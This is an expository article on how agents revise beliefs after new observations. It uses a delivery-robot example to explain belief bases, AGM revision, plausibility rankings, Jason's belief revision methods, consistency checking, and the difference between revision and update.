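# How an agent revises its beliefs when new observations arrive

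## What a belief revision function does

Belief revision is the process by which an agent changes its beliefs when new information arrives, especially when it contradicts something the agent already believes. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a delivery robot, or a program that manages a power grid. Some of an agent's beliefs will eventually be false because it can't observe everything, its sensors make errors, and the world changes after it has looked. The belief revision function is the part of the agent that corrects these beliefs. It takes the agent's current beliefs and a new observation, and returns the agent's updated beliefs.

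Most of the logical theory of belief revision treats belief as a yes-or-no matter, so an agent either believes a claim or doesn't. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* contrasts believing that it will rain tomorrow with being 95% confident that it will, which is one of infinitely many possible degrees of confidence. Agents that work with degrees revise them by probability theory.

### What the agent stores

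Take a delivery robot in an office building. Its memory holds two sentences:

- *o*: the door is open.
- *o → c*: if the door is open, the route is clear.

These two sentences are the robot's belief base, the finite set of sentences that an agent stores explicitly as its beliefs. The robot has not stored *c*, "the route is clear", but *c* follows from what it has stored. A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it is true in every situation in which all of them are true. The belief set, written Cn(B), contains all the logical consequences of a base B, including the stored sentences themselves. Saying that the robot believes *c* means only that *c* is in its belief set.

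A belief set is infinite. If it contains *c*, it also contains "*c* or the lift is broken", "*c* or the lift is not broken", and so on. No person or machine could work through all of it, so it is an odd model of a mind. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore proposed that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) adopts this reading.

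The belief set contains everything in the base, but the base is still worth keeping because two agents can believe the same things and react differently to the same news. Suppose a second robot stores *o* and *c* as two separate facts, with no rule between them. Its belief set is identical to the first robot's. When both learn that the door is closed, they both drop *o*. The first robot also stops believing *c*, because *o* was its only reason for believing it, while the second still believes that the route is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which two people predict an MP's vote, one from her party's position and the other independently of it.

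### Why a contradiction does so much harm

A set of sentences is consistent if they can all be true together. The robot's base is consistent. If the robot now adds *¬c*, "the route is not clear", and removes nothing, the base contains *o*, *o → c* and *¬c*, which cannot all be true.

A reasoner that uses classical logic can derive any sentence from a contradiction. The robot can derive *c* from the door belief and the rule. From *c* it can derive "*c* or the battery is empty", because an "or" sentence is true whenever one half of it is. But the base also contains *¬c*, which rules out the first half, so the robot can conclude that the battery is empty. The same steps prove that the battery is full, that the robot should drive forward, and that it should not. Gärdenfors (1992) concludes in *Belief Revision* that there is exactly one inconsistent belief set, the set of all sentences in the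 language. An agent with that belief set believes every sentence and its negation, so its beliefs no longer help it choose between actions.

Inconsistent bases, unlike inconsistent belief sets, can still differ from one another, so a robot that works on its base can still find the three sentences that clash. A robot that had kept only the belief set could not, because an inconsistent belief set contains every sentence in the language.

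Many practical systems avoid the explosion by limiting what they store. According to de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan in *BDI Agent Architectures*, many agent programming languages allow only positive facts in the belief base, so no stored fact can be the negation of another. The programmer must then define extra positive facts, such as "block 1 is clear" to record that no block stands on block 1. Facts can still conflict in meaning. If a programmer represents "door open" and "door closed" as unrelated facts, the robot can store both, and a consistency check will not detect the conflict unless the programmer has also supplied a rule that the two exclude each other.

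### The function's place in the agent's cycle

The input to revision is a percept, a single item that the agent receives from its sensors or other sources at a given moment. It may be a distance reading, a camera frame or a message from another robot. The logical theory assumes that some earlier process has turned the percept into a sentence such as *¬c*.

A common design for agents, the belief-desire-intention or BDI architecture, places the revision function directly after perception. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work of 1987 on practical reasoning. Beliefs are the agent's information about its environment, other agents and itself; desires are the states of affairs it would like to bring about; intentions are the goals it has committed itself to pursuing. De Silva and colleagues describe the agent's operation as a loop, which in outline has four stages:

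1. Perceive: the robot reads its sensors.
2. Revise: it brings its beliefs into line with the percepts.
3. Deliberate: it settles what to pursue and picks a plan that suits its current beliefs, for instance to deliver the parcel through the door.
4. Act: it carries out the next step of the plan, and the loop begins again.

In symbols, the second stage is

brf : ℘(Bel) × P → ℘(Bel)

where Bel is the set of all sentences the agent could believe, ℘(Bel) is the collection of all sets of such sentences, and P is the set of possible percepts. A set of beliefs and a percept go in, and a set of beliefs comes out. The notation leaves open how the function arrives at its answer. It does not even require that the answer be consistent.

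Jason, a widely used interpreter for the agent language AgentSpeak, has a method called brf that programmers can replace with their own. *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak*, by Alechina, Bordini and colleagues, describes a version that receives a list of beliefs to add and a list to delete, and returns the additions and deletions it actually made. Jason's default method at the time did not check additions for consistency, so an agent could believe both a sentence and its negation unless its programmer prevented it.

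The agent deliberates from whatever the second stage returns, so a mistake there quickly affects its behaviour. Coelho and Nogueira tested this in *Probabilistic Perception Revision in AGENTSPEAK(L)*, using Jason's gold-mining simulation. Each miner scans a three-by-three grid of cells, and they made the sensors misreport cells at rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with ten runs of 700 time steps for each team at each rate. When the misreadings entered the agents' beliefs uncorrected, even low error rates clearly reduced the gold the miners gathered.

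### One percept, four diagnoses

The robot at the door still believes *o*, the rule, and therefore *c*. Its range sensor now returns a reading that its software translates as *¬c*, meaning that the route is not clear. The reading has at least four possible explanations.

- The percept is wrong. The sensor has misread, the route is clear, and nothing in the base needs to change.
- The door belief was wrong. The door was closed all along, and the robot recorded it as open by mistake.
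- The rule is wrong. The door is open, but a cleaning trolley is standing in the doorway.
- The world has changed. The door was open when the robot recorded it, and somebody has shut it since. The old belief was true and has gone out of date. Researchers call a change of belief made for this reason an update.

The right response depends on the case. If a sensor misfired, a second reading would reveal the error. If a trolley is blocking the robot's path, the robot might do best to wait a minute, and if a closed door is blocking it, the robot might do best to look for another way round.

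The sentences *o*, *o → c* and *¬c* cannot all be true, but removing any one of them leaves a consistent pair, so logic alone cannot determine which diagnosis is correct. Gärdenfors introduces the subject with a similar puzzle. A database contains the sentences that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. One of the four sentences has to go, and removing any of them would restore consistency. Someone who gives up the generalisation about swans must still decide whether to keep a weaker one, such as that all European swans except this one are white. Similarly, the robot could delete its rule "if the door is open, the route is clear" or keep it with an exception for trolleys.

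### Three operations

The theory distinguishes three ways to change a set of beliefs K by a sentence *p*.

- Expansion, K + *p*: add *p* and remove nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ *p*: remove enough that *p* no longer follows.
- Revision, K \* *p*: add *p* and remove whatever stands in the way of consistency.

Expansion by *¬c* would give the robot the useless base described above. Contraction by *c* requires the robot to give up either the door belief or the rule, because it never stored *c* and so cannot delete it. Revision by *¬c* requires the same choice and then adds *¬c*.

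Only expansion can be defined in purely logical terms. K + *p* is everything that follows from K together with *p*. For contraction and revision, several results can be equally good logically, but a function must return one of them, so the choice has to depend on something outside logic. Gärdenfors concedes that requiring a single result is a strong assumption, since an agent often lacks the information to single one out.

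### Ranking the possibilities

A belief revision function usually comes from some ordering of the possibilities. Friedman and Halpern observe in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that most approaches to belief change that don't use probabilities need such an ordering, explicitly or implicitly. A convenient kind, which grew out of work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in 1988, uses whole numbers. Each possible state of the world receives a plausibility rank, with 0 for the most plausible states and higher numbers for more surprising ones. At least one state must have rank 0, and a sentence takes the rank of the least surprising state in which it is true. The agent believes whatever is true in all the states of rank 0.

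With two sentences, *o* and *c*, there are four possible states. The robot's designer might rank them like this:

| State | Door | Route | Rank | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *o*, *c* | open | clear | 0 | Things are as the robot believes |
| *¬o*, *¬c* | closed | not clear | 1 | The closed door blocks the route |
| *o*, *¬c* | open | not clear | 2 | Something stands in the open doorway |
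| *¬o*, *c* | closed | clear | 3 | The route does not depend on the door after all |

To revise by a sentence, the agent sets aside every state in which the sentence is false and believes what holds in the lowest-ranked states that remain. *Conditional indifference and conditional preservation* attributes this method to work by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl in 1997. When *¬c* arrives, the robot sets aside the two states in which the route is clear. Of the other two, the state in which the door is closed has the lower rank, so the robot concludes that the door is closed. It keeps its rule, which concerns only what happens when the door is open.

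If the designer had swapped ranks 1 and 2, the same percept would have led the robot to keep its belief about the door and abandon the rule. Both versions of the robot reason correctly, but they differ in which possibility they ranked as more surprising beforehand. That ranking depends on how often people in the building shut the door and how often they leave trolleys in the doorway.

The table also covers only two of the four diagnoses. Its states describe the door and the route at a single moment, so no row represents a faulty sensor or a door that was open a minute ago and is closed now. A designer who wants the robot to consider those explanations has to add them to the states. Recording whether the sensor works would double the table to eight rows, and recording the door at two times would double it again.

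### Two origins

The study of belief revision grew from two separate traditions, one in computing and one in philosophy. Programmers had always needed procedures to change databases, and in the 1970s researchers in artificial intelligence began to build more elaborate ones. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, for example, records the reasons for each belief. By 1980, Doyle and Philip London could list about 250 papers in a selected bibliography of the area (Almeida and Casals 2026, *From Doyle to AGM*). In philosophy, Levi and William Harper worked during the 1970s on what rational change of belief requires. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors had been studying conditional sentences, when the three began working together. In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), they set out a general theory of contraction and revision,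 with postulates that any rational operation should satisfy. The theory, called AGM after their initials, still forms the core of the field.

The two traditions have not fully merged. Almeida and Casals find that the early programs were practical but had no general standard for judging their results, and that AGM supplies one but offers little guidance on data structures, algorithms or where an agent should get its preferences among beliefs.

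### The order of the steps

The robot takes several steps to get from a percept to new beliefs, and their order matters. If it chose between the door belief and the rule before considering whether the sensor was wrong, one bad reading could make it give up a true belief.

1. Record the observation and check it against the base. The robot stores *¬c* as something it has observed, and finds that it clashes with *o* and the rule taken together.
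2. Ask whether the world has changed since the robot recorded *o*, or whether *o* was false from the start.
3. Decide whether to believe the observation.
4. If the observation stands, choose which older belief to give up.
5. Withdraw the conclusions that depended on the discarded belief. If the robot had inferred from *c* that the parcel would arrive by noon, that expectation has lost its support.
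6. Prepare for the next percept. The old ranks put an open door and a clear route at 0, which the robot no longer believes, so it needs new ranks before it can revise again.

AGM revision in its original form deals with the fourth step. It assumes that the incoming sentence has already been accepted, and it does not represent the sensor that produced the sentence or the passage of time. Truth maintenance systems were built mainly for the fifth step.

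## Recording an observation and checking it against the belief base

At 10:42 the robot's range sensor returns a short distance, and its software classes the reading as "blocked". The robot must store this observation as a sentence before it can compare it with its beliefs, and it has at least two sentences to choose from:

- *s*: the range sensor read "blocked" at 10:42.
- *¬c*: the route is not clear.

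*¬c* does not follow from *s*. A smear on the sensor could produce the same reading in an empty corridor, making *s* true and *¬c* false. *Perceptual Reasoning*, a paper on the OSCAR architecture for artificial agents, describes perception as a process that starts when something stimulates a sensor and ends when the agent has formed beliefs about its surroundings. The sentence *s* belongs near the start of that process and *¬c* at its end.

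The robot can safely accept *s* automatically because *s* concerns only the robot's own input. In *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern make this point about the success postulate, which requires an agent to always believe the new information after revising by it. They find the postulate acceptable for sentences about sensor readings but much less reasonable for sentences about the outside world, since a faulty observation may contradict something the agent has very good reason to believe.

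A robot that has stored only *s* cannot yet conclude anything about the corridor. It also needs a rule that connects readings to the world, such as *s ∧ w → ¬c*, where ∧ means "and" and *w* is the sentence that the range sensor is working. From *s*, *w* and this rule, the robot can derive *¬c*. This takes more sentences than storing *¬c* directly, but it lets the robot represent a faulty sensor. If the robot later decides that the reading was wrong, it gives up *w* and keeps *s*, which is still a true record of what the sensor returned.

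### Two scenarios for observations

In *Belief Revision: A Critique*, Friedman and Halpern argue that we must settle what an observation is before we can judge a postulate about belief change. They describe two scenarios.

The first approach treats observations as knowledge. The agent's sensors are reliable, so whatever it observes is true, and it adds each observation to a set of known sentences that it never gives up. Its other beliefs are guesses based on this set. If states are ranked by plausibility, an observation gives an infinite rank to every state in which it is false, which makes those states impossible. The order of observations does not matter, because observing *p* and then *q* has the same effect as observing both at once.

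An agent in this scenario can't observe *p* and later *¬p* unless the world has changed in between. For example, the robot's ranking covers four states, two with a clear route and two without. If the robot treats *¬c* as knowledge, it rules out the two states with a clear route. If the next reading is "clear" and the robot treats *c* as knowledge too, it must also rule out the other two, which leaves no possible state.

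In the second scenario, the agent weighs an observation against its existing beliefs and may reject it. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one experiment, though she might after several.

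Boutilier and colleagues develop the second scenario by separating observing *p* from *p* being true. An agent that learns *p* for certain gives it a probability of 1, but one that learns only that it has observed *p* must consider how likely *p* was beforehand and how often such observations are correct. Their example is a market researcher who sends several questionnaires to the same person and expects people to exaggerate their salaries. At first she believes that the salary is $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. She thinks the person will most likely either overstate it by $20,000 every time, or overstate it by $10,000 at first and by $10,000 more on each later questionnaire. When the first two answers are $60,000 and $70,000, she concludes that the salary is $50,000, even though the person never gave that figure.

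The success postulate would rule out this conclusion. It would also require the agent to believe its most recent observation, however many earlier ones conflicted with it.

For the robot, the two scenarios suit different sentences. Friedman and Halpern note that an agent with unreliable sensors can still treat its readings as knowledge, provided it distinguishes each reading from the state of the world it measures. So the robot can add *s* to its knowledge and weigh *¬c* against *o* and *o → c*. Two readings a minute apart, one "blocked" and one "clear", are then consistent, since a sensor can return both.

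If an agent keeps every reading, its record grows with each one. Boutilier and colleagues show that an agent can discard earlier readings if the chance of a reading depends only on the present state of the world and not on those earlier readings. The agent's current ranking of the states then contains everything it needs from the past. The assumption fails for a respondent who exaggerates more each time. It also fails for a smeared sensor, which repeats the same error at every reading, so that ten readings are hardly better evidence than one.

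### Labels for source and time

A sentence such as *¬c* doesn't show where it came from, so an agent should store its source separately. Jason, the agent platform described above, does this by attaching labels to beliefs. As Alechina and colleagues explain, the label "percept" marks a belief that came from the agent's sensors, "self" marks one the agent added while carrying out a plan, and another agent's name marks one that arrived in a message. When two beliefs clash, the agent can use the labels to prefer one source to another. A programmer can add other labels, such as a degree of certainty.

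Each recorded sentence also needs a time label. If the robot knows that it recorded *o* at 9:15 and *¬c* at 10:42, it can consider whether somebody shut the door in between. Without the times, it knows only that the two sentences conflict.

Jason ignores labels when it decides whether a percept is new, so a belief can keep an outdated label. Hubner (2024), one of Jason's developers, explained this to a user who complained in April 2024 that his program kept supplying a temperature percept with a new number in its label, while the agent's belief kept the first number. Likewise, if the robot perceived "blocked" at 10:42 and again at 10:43, the time label on its belief would still be 10:42. Hubner suggested moving the number into the fact itself. Alternatively, the programmer can replace the method that handles percepts.

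### When a percept goes missing

Sensors also inform an agent by what they leave out. Suppose that the robot perceived an open door in the last cycle and that the latest list of percepts contains nothing about the door. Williams, in *The Jason Interpreter*, gives the two rules that Jason applies by default:

1. Add every percept in the new list that is not yet in the belief base.
2. Delete every belief that is no longer in the list.

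The second rule applies only to beliefs that carry the percept label, as program code changed by the developer jomifred (2013) shows. The rule does not remove beliefs that come from messages or the agent's own plans. Each addition or deletion creates an event, which can trigger a plan. For example, if a red box disappears, the agent deletes its belief about the box's colour and may start a plan to respond.

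Deletion is right when the list covers everything the agent could perceive. A simulated environment can supply such a list, and so can a battery gauge that reports every cycle. If the gauge stops reporting "battery low", the battery is no longer low.

Deleting a belief is wrong when the thing it describes has merely dropped out of view. If the robot turns a corner and its camera no longer faces the door, Jason deletes *o*. The door hasn't moved, but the robot has lost its only reason to think that the route is clear. Jason would generate the same event if the door had closed or the camera had failed, so a plan triggered by that event can't distinguish the three cases.

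The same choice arises on other platforms. *Task goals and multi-tasking* describes a system for robots that also removes old percepts with each new batch. The documentation of Active Components' *DefaultBDIVisionProcessor*, which handles vision for agents on the Jadex platform, lists separate actions for removing an object and for removing outdated information, and a setting for how far the agent can see. A programmer can use these to write a more careful rule, so that the robot deletes its belief about the door only if the door should have been visible and wasn't. Otherwise it keeps the belief and the time it last saw the door. In Jason, the programmer can get a similar effect with a plan that responds to the percept by storing a separate note labelled "self", which survives the deletion.

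Losing the belief that the door is open is different from believing that it is closed. Jason distinguishes the two with separate kinds of negation, one for "the agent does not believe that the door is open" and one for "the agent believes that the door is not open". An agent that believes neither that the door is open nor that it is not open is uncertain, and Jason's FAQ shows how a plan can test for this.

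### How Jason divides the work

In 2006, Jason, an agent platform, used a single method, brf, to handle both percepts and the beliefs that agents added in their plans. It now has two methods, described on its documentation page *Class Agent*. The belief update method, buf, receives all the current percepts, adds or removes beliefs to match them, and returns the number of changes. The belief revision method, brf, receives one belief to add or delete and the intention that led to the change, and it can report that the revision failed.

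Neither buf nor the revision method, brf, checks for consistency by default. Programmers can replace either one, but a check in brf alone may miss contradictions that come from the sensors. In the code that jomifred (2009) corrected, the platform labels each percept and adds it directly to the belief base without calling brf. A programmer who wants to catch these contradictions should therefore put a check in buf as well.

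### The check, step by step

Suppose the robot has derived *¬c* from its reading and now checks whether *¬c* is consistent with the belief base. The base contains *o*, *o → c*, and an unrelated belief *b*, that the battery is charged. The check has four steps.

1. Add the percept provisionally. The robot works on a copy of the base, so that it can still reject *¬c* later without having damaged its beliefs.
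2. Derive consequences. From *o* and *o → c* it derives *c*.
3. Look for a contradiction. The copy now yields both *c* and *¬c*.
4. Isolate the minimal conflict sets. A minimal conflict set is a set of sentences that cannot all be true, but can be once any one of them is removed.

A simple way to carry out the fourth step is to leave out the sentences one at a time. If the rest still can't all be true, the sentence wasn't needed for the conflict, and the robot leaves it out for good. Otherwise, the robot puts it back.

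| Sentence left out | Can the rest all be true? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | No | Leaves it out |
| *o* | Yes | Puts it back |
| *o → c* | Yes | Puts it back |
| *¬c* | Yes | Puts it back |

The result is the minimal conflict set {*o*, *o → c*, *¬c*}. It no longer includes the battery belief, so the robot has no reason to revise that belief.

If the robot includes the reading itself, the set has five members: *o*, *o → c*, *s*, *w* and *s ∧ w → ¬c*. The robot treats *s* as knowledge, so four candidates remain, and one of them is the belief that the sensor works. (Agents that store numerical estimates usually compare a reading with a prediction instead, and use a gate, a test that rejects readings too far from what they predicted.)

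A base can contain several minimal conflict sets. Suppose another robot has sent a message that it has just driven through (*m*), and the first robot has the rule *m → c*. Then {*m*, *m → c*, *¬c*} is a second conflict set. Giving up *o* would resolve only the first conflict. To resolve both, the first robot must either reject *¬c*, which belongs to both sets, or give up at least one older belief from each.

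The number of minimal conflict sets can grow quickly. Suppose a route is clear if all ten of its doors are open, and the belief base holds two separate reports that each door is open. Any choice of one report per door is enough to derive that the route is clear, so a single observation that the route is blocked produces 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal conflict sets.

### What the check costs

A set of sentences is consistent if some possible state makes them all true. With *n* yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ states, about a million for 20 facts and more than a billion billion for 60. Checking consistency in full propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", is NP-complete. A program can quickly verify that a given state makes every sentence true, but every known general method for deciding whether such a state exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Many large bases are much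 easier to check, but a designer can't assume that a given one will be.

Revising a belief base can be harder than checking an observation against it. Alechina and colleagues report that revision problems range from NP-complete, for one standard method, to ones that a program could solve efficiently only with instant answers to many consistency questions. Bernhard Nebel analysed several of these cases. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that working out what follows from the revised beliefs is harder still under several well-known methods. Even instant answers to consistency questions would probably not make those methods efficient.

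Limiting what the agent can store can reduce the computation needed. If the base contains only simple facts and their negations, the program can find a contradiction by looking up whether the opposite of a new fact is already there. Rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one" add little computation, because a program can apply them one after another until nothing new follows. Alechina and colleagues use this approach in an efficient revision algorithm for Jason. However, the robot can no longer store a sentence such as "either the door or the lift is out of order" unless it knows which.

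Another way is to check only the beliefs that bear on the percept. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) recounts Cooper's 1971 definition of relevance for document retrieval, by which a sentence is relevant to a conclusion if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which the conclusion follows. By this definition, *o* and *o → c* are relevant to *c*, and the battery belief is not. When *¬c* arrives, the robot can start from the rules that lead to *c*, work back to the facts they need, and ignore the rest of the base. This saves a lot of work if the base falls into loosely connected parts, but little if most beliefs are linked.

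An agent can also discard irrelevant percepts before the check. *Experimental analysis of the effect of filtering perceptions in BDI agents* (2018) proposes such a filter for Jason, because large numbers of irrelevant percepts take up processing time. However, a filter designed for one goal can discard information needed for another. In Rakow's example, a car approaching a crossing must slow down for pedestrians regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. Their number becomes relevant if the car also has the goal of saving time, since a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker.

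A third option is to postpone the revision. Coradeschi's *Reasoning with Unreliable Observations in the Features and Fluent Approach* describes an agent that reasons about a changing system and detects a wrong observation when it leads to a contradiction. The agent then constructs alternative consistent descriptions of the system. Because this takes a lot of computation, Coradeschi defines a delayed revision that waits for several steps, and proves that it gives results similar to those of immediate revision. The robot still has to act in the meantime, so it should mark the sentences in the conflict set as disputed and avoid plans that depend on them, such as driving through the door.

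### How failure shows itself

A contradictory pair in the base is the clearest sign that the check has failed. A Jason agent can hold both *c* and *¬c* without any error message, and its behaviour may look normal. Suppose the robot has one delivery plan for a clear route and another for a route that is not clear. With both sentences in the base, both plans are applicable, and Williams notes that Jason by default takes whichever comes first. The robot will drive at the obstacle or make a detour, depending on the order in which its programmer wrote the plans. A programmer can catch such pairs by searching the base for them at the end of each cycle.

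A check can also be correct but too slow. If the sensor delivers ten readings a second and each check takes 0.3 seconds, the robot handles only about 200 of the 600 readings that arrive in the first minute. At the end of that minute it is checking a reading that is 40 seconds old, and the delay keeps growing. Time labels make this fault easy to detect because they show how old each reading is when the robot checks it. The robot could skip readings to keep up, but it would then miss two out of every three, perhaps including the one taken just as somebody shut the door.

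## Deciding whether the world has changed or the old belief was wrong

Suppose the robot recorded at 9:15 that the door was open, and at noon its camera shows the door closed. If the noon picture is right (the next step deals with faulty observations), either somebody has shut the door since 9:15, or it was closed all along and the robot recorded it wrongly.

Either way the robot ends up believing that the door is closed, but its conclusions about the morning differ. Suppose it had inferred that a second robot, which set out at ten, got through the door with its parcel. If somebody shut the door at half past eleven, that inference still holds. If the door was never open, the parcel has probably not arrived, and the robot should recheck the other things it recorded at 9:15.

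When researchers contrast revision with update, they use "revision" only for correcting a belief that was already false. Revision and update need different methods because the same fact can lead to different beliefs depending on whether it was true all along or became true through a change in the world.

### The book and the magazine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. An agent that knows only this considers two states possible. It then hears either that there is a book on the table or that somebody has since put a book there.

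| State of the table | Possible at first | Possible after "there is a book" | Possible after "a book has been put there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magazine only | Yes | No | No |
| Both | No | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

In revision, the agent takes "there is a book" to describe the table as it was all along. It rules out the state with only a magazine and concludes that there is no magazine.

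"A book has been put there" describes an event, so the agent works out what that event would have done in each state it considered possible, a process called update. If the table held only a book, it still holds only a book. If it held only a magazine, it now holds both. The agent can't tell which case is true, so it believes that there is a book and has no opinion about whether there is a magazine.

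In this example, the agent can tell from the wording of the message which method to use. It could not tell from a camera image, because a door that somebody has just shut looks the same as one that was never open.

### Two recipes

In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave a general method for revision, which corrects a belief that was wrong, and another for update, which changes a belief because the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern explain both operations in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*.

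- Revision: rank all states by how close they are to the agent's beliefs as a whole, with the believed states closest. Keep the closest states in which the new sentence is true.
- Update: take each believed state separately and find the states nearest to it in which the new sentence is true. Then join the results for all the believed states.

Suppose the distance between two states is the number of facts on which they differ. The book-only state is one of the believed states, so its distance from the beliefs is zero, and revision keeps only that state. Update also requires a successor for the magazine-only state. The nearest state with the book is the one with both items, which is one change away. The book-only state is two changes away, because the magazine would also have to be removed.

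Distances can differ by direction. If the door has a spring, going from open to closed is a smaller change than going from closed to open.

When the new sentence is consistent with the agent's beliefs, revision adds it and keeps every existing belief, but update can still remove one. The agent at the table believed that the book and the magazine were not both there, but no longer believes this after the update. Update also can't repair a contradiction, because an agent with inconsistent beliefs considers no state possible, and update then has no state to change.

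Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed eight postulates for update, as AGM had done for revision. One of them requires that an agent change nothing when it updates by a sentence it already believes. Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, describe a theory that violates this postulate because an action can have effects besides making that sentence true. For example, pressing the button of an automatic door that is already open leaves the door open but may turn on the hall light. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, examined ten update operations from the literature and found that most of them violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable anyway.

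### When the agent acts between observations

An agent's actions change the world, and the agent usually knows how. After acting, it can update its beliefs by replacing each state it considers possible with the state the action would produce from it. (The prediction step of a probabilistic filter does the same with probabilities.) A designer might therefore have the agent update its beliefs after every action and revise them after every observation.

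Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, show how this goes wrong, starting from a problem Robert Moore posed in 1985. An agent dips white litmus paper into a beaker that contains either an acid or a base. The paper turns red in an acid and blue in a base. The agent begins with two possible states, and the dip turns them into "red paper, acid" and "blue paper, base". When the agent sees red, it keeps only the first state. It now believes that the beaker holds an acid and did so before the dip.

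That case causes no trouble. Hunter and Delgrande then add the possibility that the paper is ordinary white paper, which never changes colour. The agent believes the paper is litmus paper, dips it, and sees it is still white.

If the agent revises its current beliefs, it looks for the white-paper states closest to "red litmus paper, acid" and "blue litmus paper, base", measured by how many facts differ. These are "white litmus paper, acid" and "white litmus paper, base", since each changes only the colour. But litmus paper can't be white after a dip, so the agent's action could not have produced either state.

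Hunter and Delgrande's method corrects the earlier beliefs instead:

1. Trace the observation back. The paper can be white after the dip only if it was plain white paper before it.
2. Revise the initial beliefs by that condition. The closest states are "plain white paper, acid" and "plain white paper, base".
3. Project the revised beliefs forward through the action. Dipping does nothing to plain paper, so both states stay as they are.

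The agent concludes that the paper was never litmus paper and that it still doesn't know what is in the beaker. In symbols, if κ is the set of states the agent initially considers possible, A the action and α the set of states that fit the observation, the result is

(κ \* α⁻¹(A)) ⋄ A

where \* is revision, ⋄ is update, and α⁻¹(A) is the set of states from which A leads to a state in α. With several actions and observations, the agent traces every observation back to the start, revises once by all the resulting conditions together, and then projects forward through all the actions.

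This takes more work than revising the current beliefs, but the agent can often avoid it. If at least one of the states it expected after acting fits the observation, it can keep those that fit, discard the rest, and get the same result. It has to go back and revise its initial beliefs only when the observation contradicts every state it expected.

The delivery robot faces the same problem if it presses an automatic door's button and the door stays shut. If it revises only its current beliefs, it might conclude that the door has power and that it pressed the button, but that the door is closed. If it also revises its beliefs about the past, it concludes that the door had no power when it pressed the button.

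The method assumes that the agent knows every action that has occurred and that none failed. A false belief must then come from a mistake about the initial state, so the robot could never conclude that somebody else had shut the door. Hunter and Delgrande mention hidden outside actions as a second source of error, but they concentrate on mistakes about the initial state.

### Belief change in the situation calculus

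The situation calculus, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes presented in 1969, is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. A situation is a state of the world together with the history of actions that led to it, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. For each fact that can change, the designer writes a rule that gives exactly the conditions under which it holds after an action. For example, a door is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was open before and the action did not close it. Because of the second condition, the designer does not have to list every action that doesn't affect the door.

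Shapiro and colleagues use this language to handle revision and update together. The plausibility ranks described earlier now apply to situations, starting with the initial ones that the agent considers possible. Two rules govern change:

- An ordinary action moves every situation forward, and each new situation inherits the rank of the one it came from. This produces update.
- A sensing action also removes every situation in which the sensor would have given a different result. If this removes all the lowest-ranked situations, the next rank determines the agent's beliefs. This produces revision.

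The example has two rooms, each with a light. Both lights are on and the agent is in room 2, but it believes that it is in room 1 with the light off. The situations that fit this belief have rank 0. At rank 1, the agent is in room 1 with the light on. At rank 2, it is in room 2 with the light on, and the light in room 1 may be on or off.

| What the agent does | Sensor result | What it then believes |
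|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | It is in room 1, where the light is off |
| Senses the light | On | It is in room 1, where the light is on |
| Senses whether it is in room 1 | No | It is in room 2, and it is unsure about the light in room 1 |
| Moves to the other room | None | It is in room 1, and it is unsure about the light there |
| Senses the light | On | It is in room 1, where the light is on |

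The first light reading removes rank 0, and the location reading removes rank 1. After the location reading, the agent also believes that it was in room 2 a moment ago and was mistaken about its location. After moving, it believes that it was right to think it was in room 2 but is no longer there. The agent can represent the difference between an error and a change in the world because situations contain their histories.

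The ranks never change, even when an action changes what is most plausible. Suppose a cat is most plausibly asleep, but most plausibly awake once somebody has phoned the house. Shapiro and colleagues handle this case without altering the ranks by adding a further fact, whether the ringer is loud enough to wake the cat. In the most plausible situations the cat is asleep and the ringer is loud, so the call wakes the cat in all of them.

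Hunter and Delgrande proved that, under some simplifying conditions, this approach is a special case of their method. Because each situation passes its rank unchanged to its successors, sensing after an action has the same effect as revising the initial beliefs and then projecting them forward.

The approach depends on accurate sensors. The agent never readmits a situation it has removed. If a reading conflicts with every remaining situation, the agent has none left, so it believes every sentence and can't recover. A designer can reduce this risk by including enough initial situations.

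### Events the agent did not see

So far, only the agent's own actions change the world. In 2004 Shapiro and Pagnucco added outside events that the agent does not observe. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2018) describe this extension in *Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*. The agent considers every history that contains its own actions in the right order and matches the sensor results it got, with any outside events in between. It prefers histories with the most plausible starting situation and, among those, the ones with the fewest outside events.

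The robot can now conclude that somebody shut the door. It will nearly always conclude that something changed, because it compares explanations first by how plausible their starting situation is and only then by how many events they require. If an open door at 9:15 has rank 0 and a closed one has rank 1, the robot will suppose that ten unseen events took place rather than conclude that it was wrong about 9:15.

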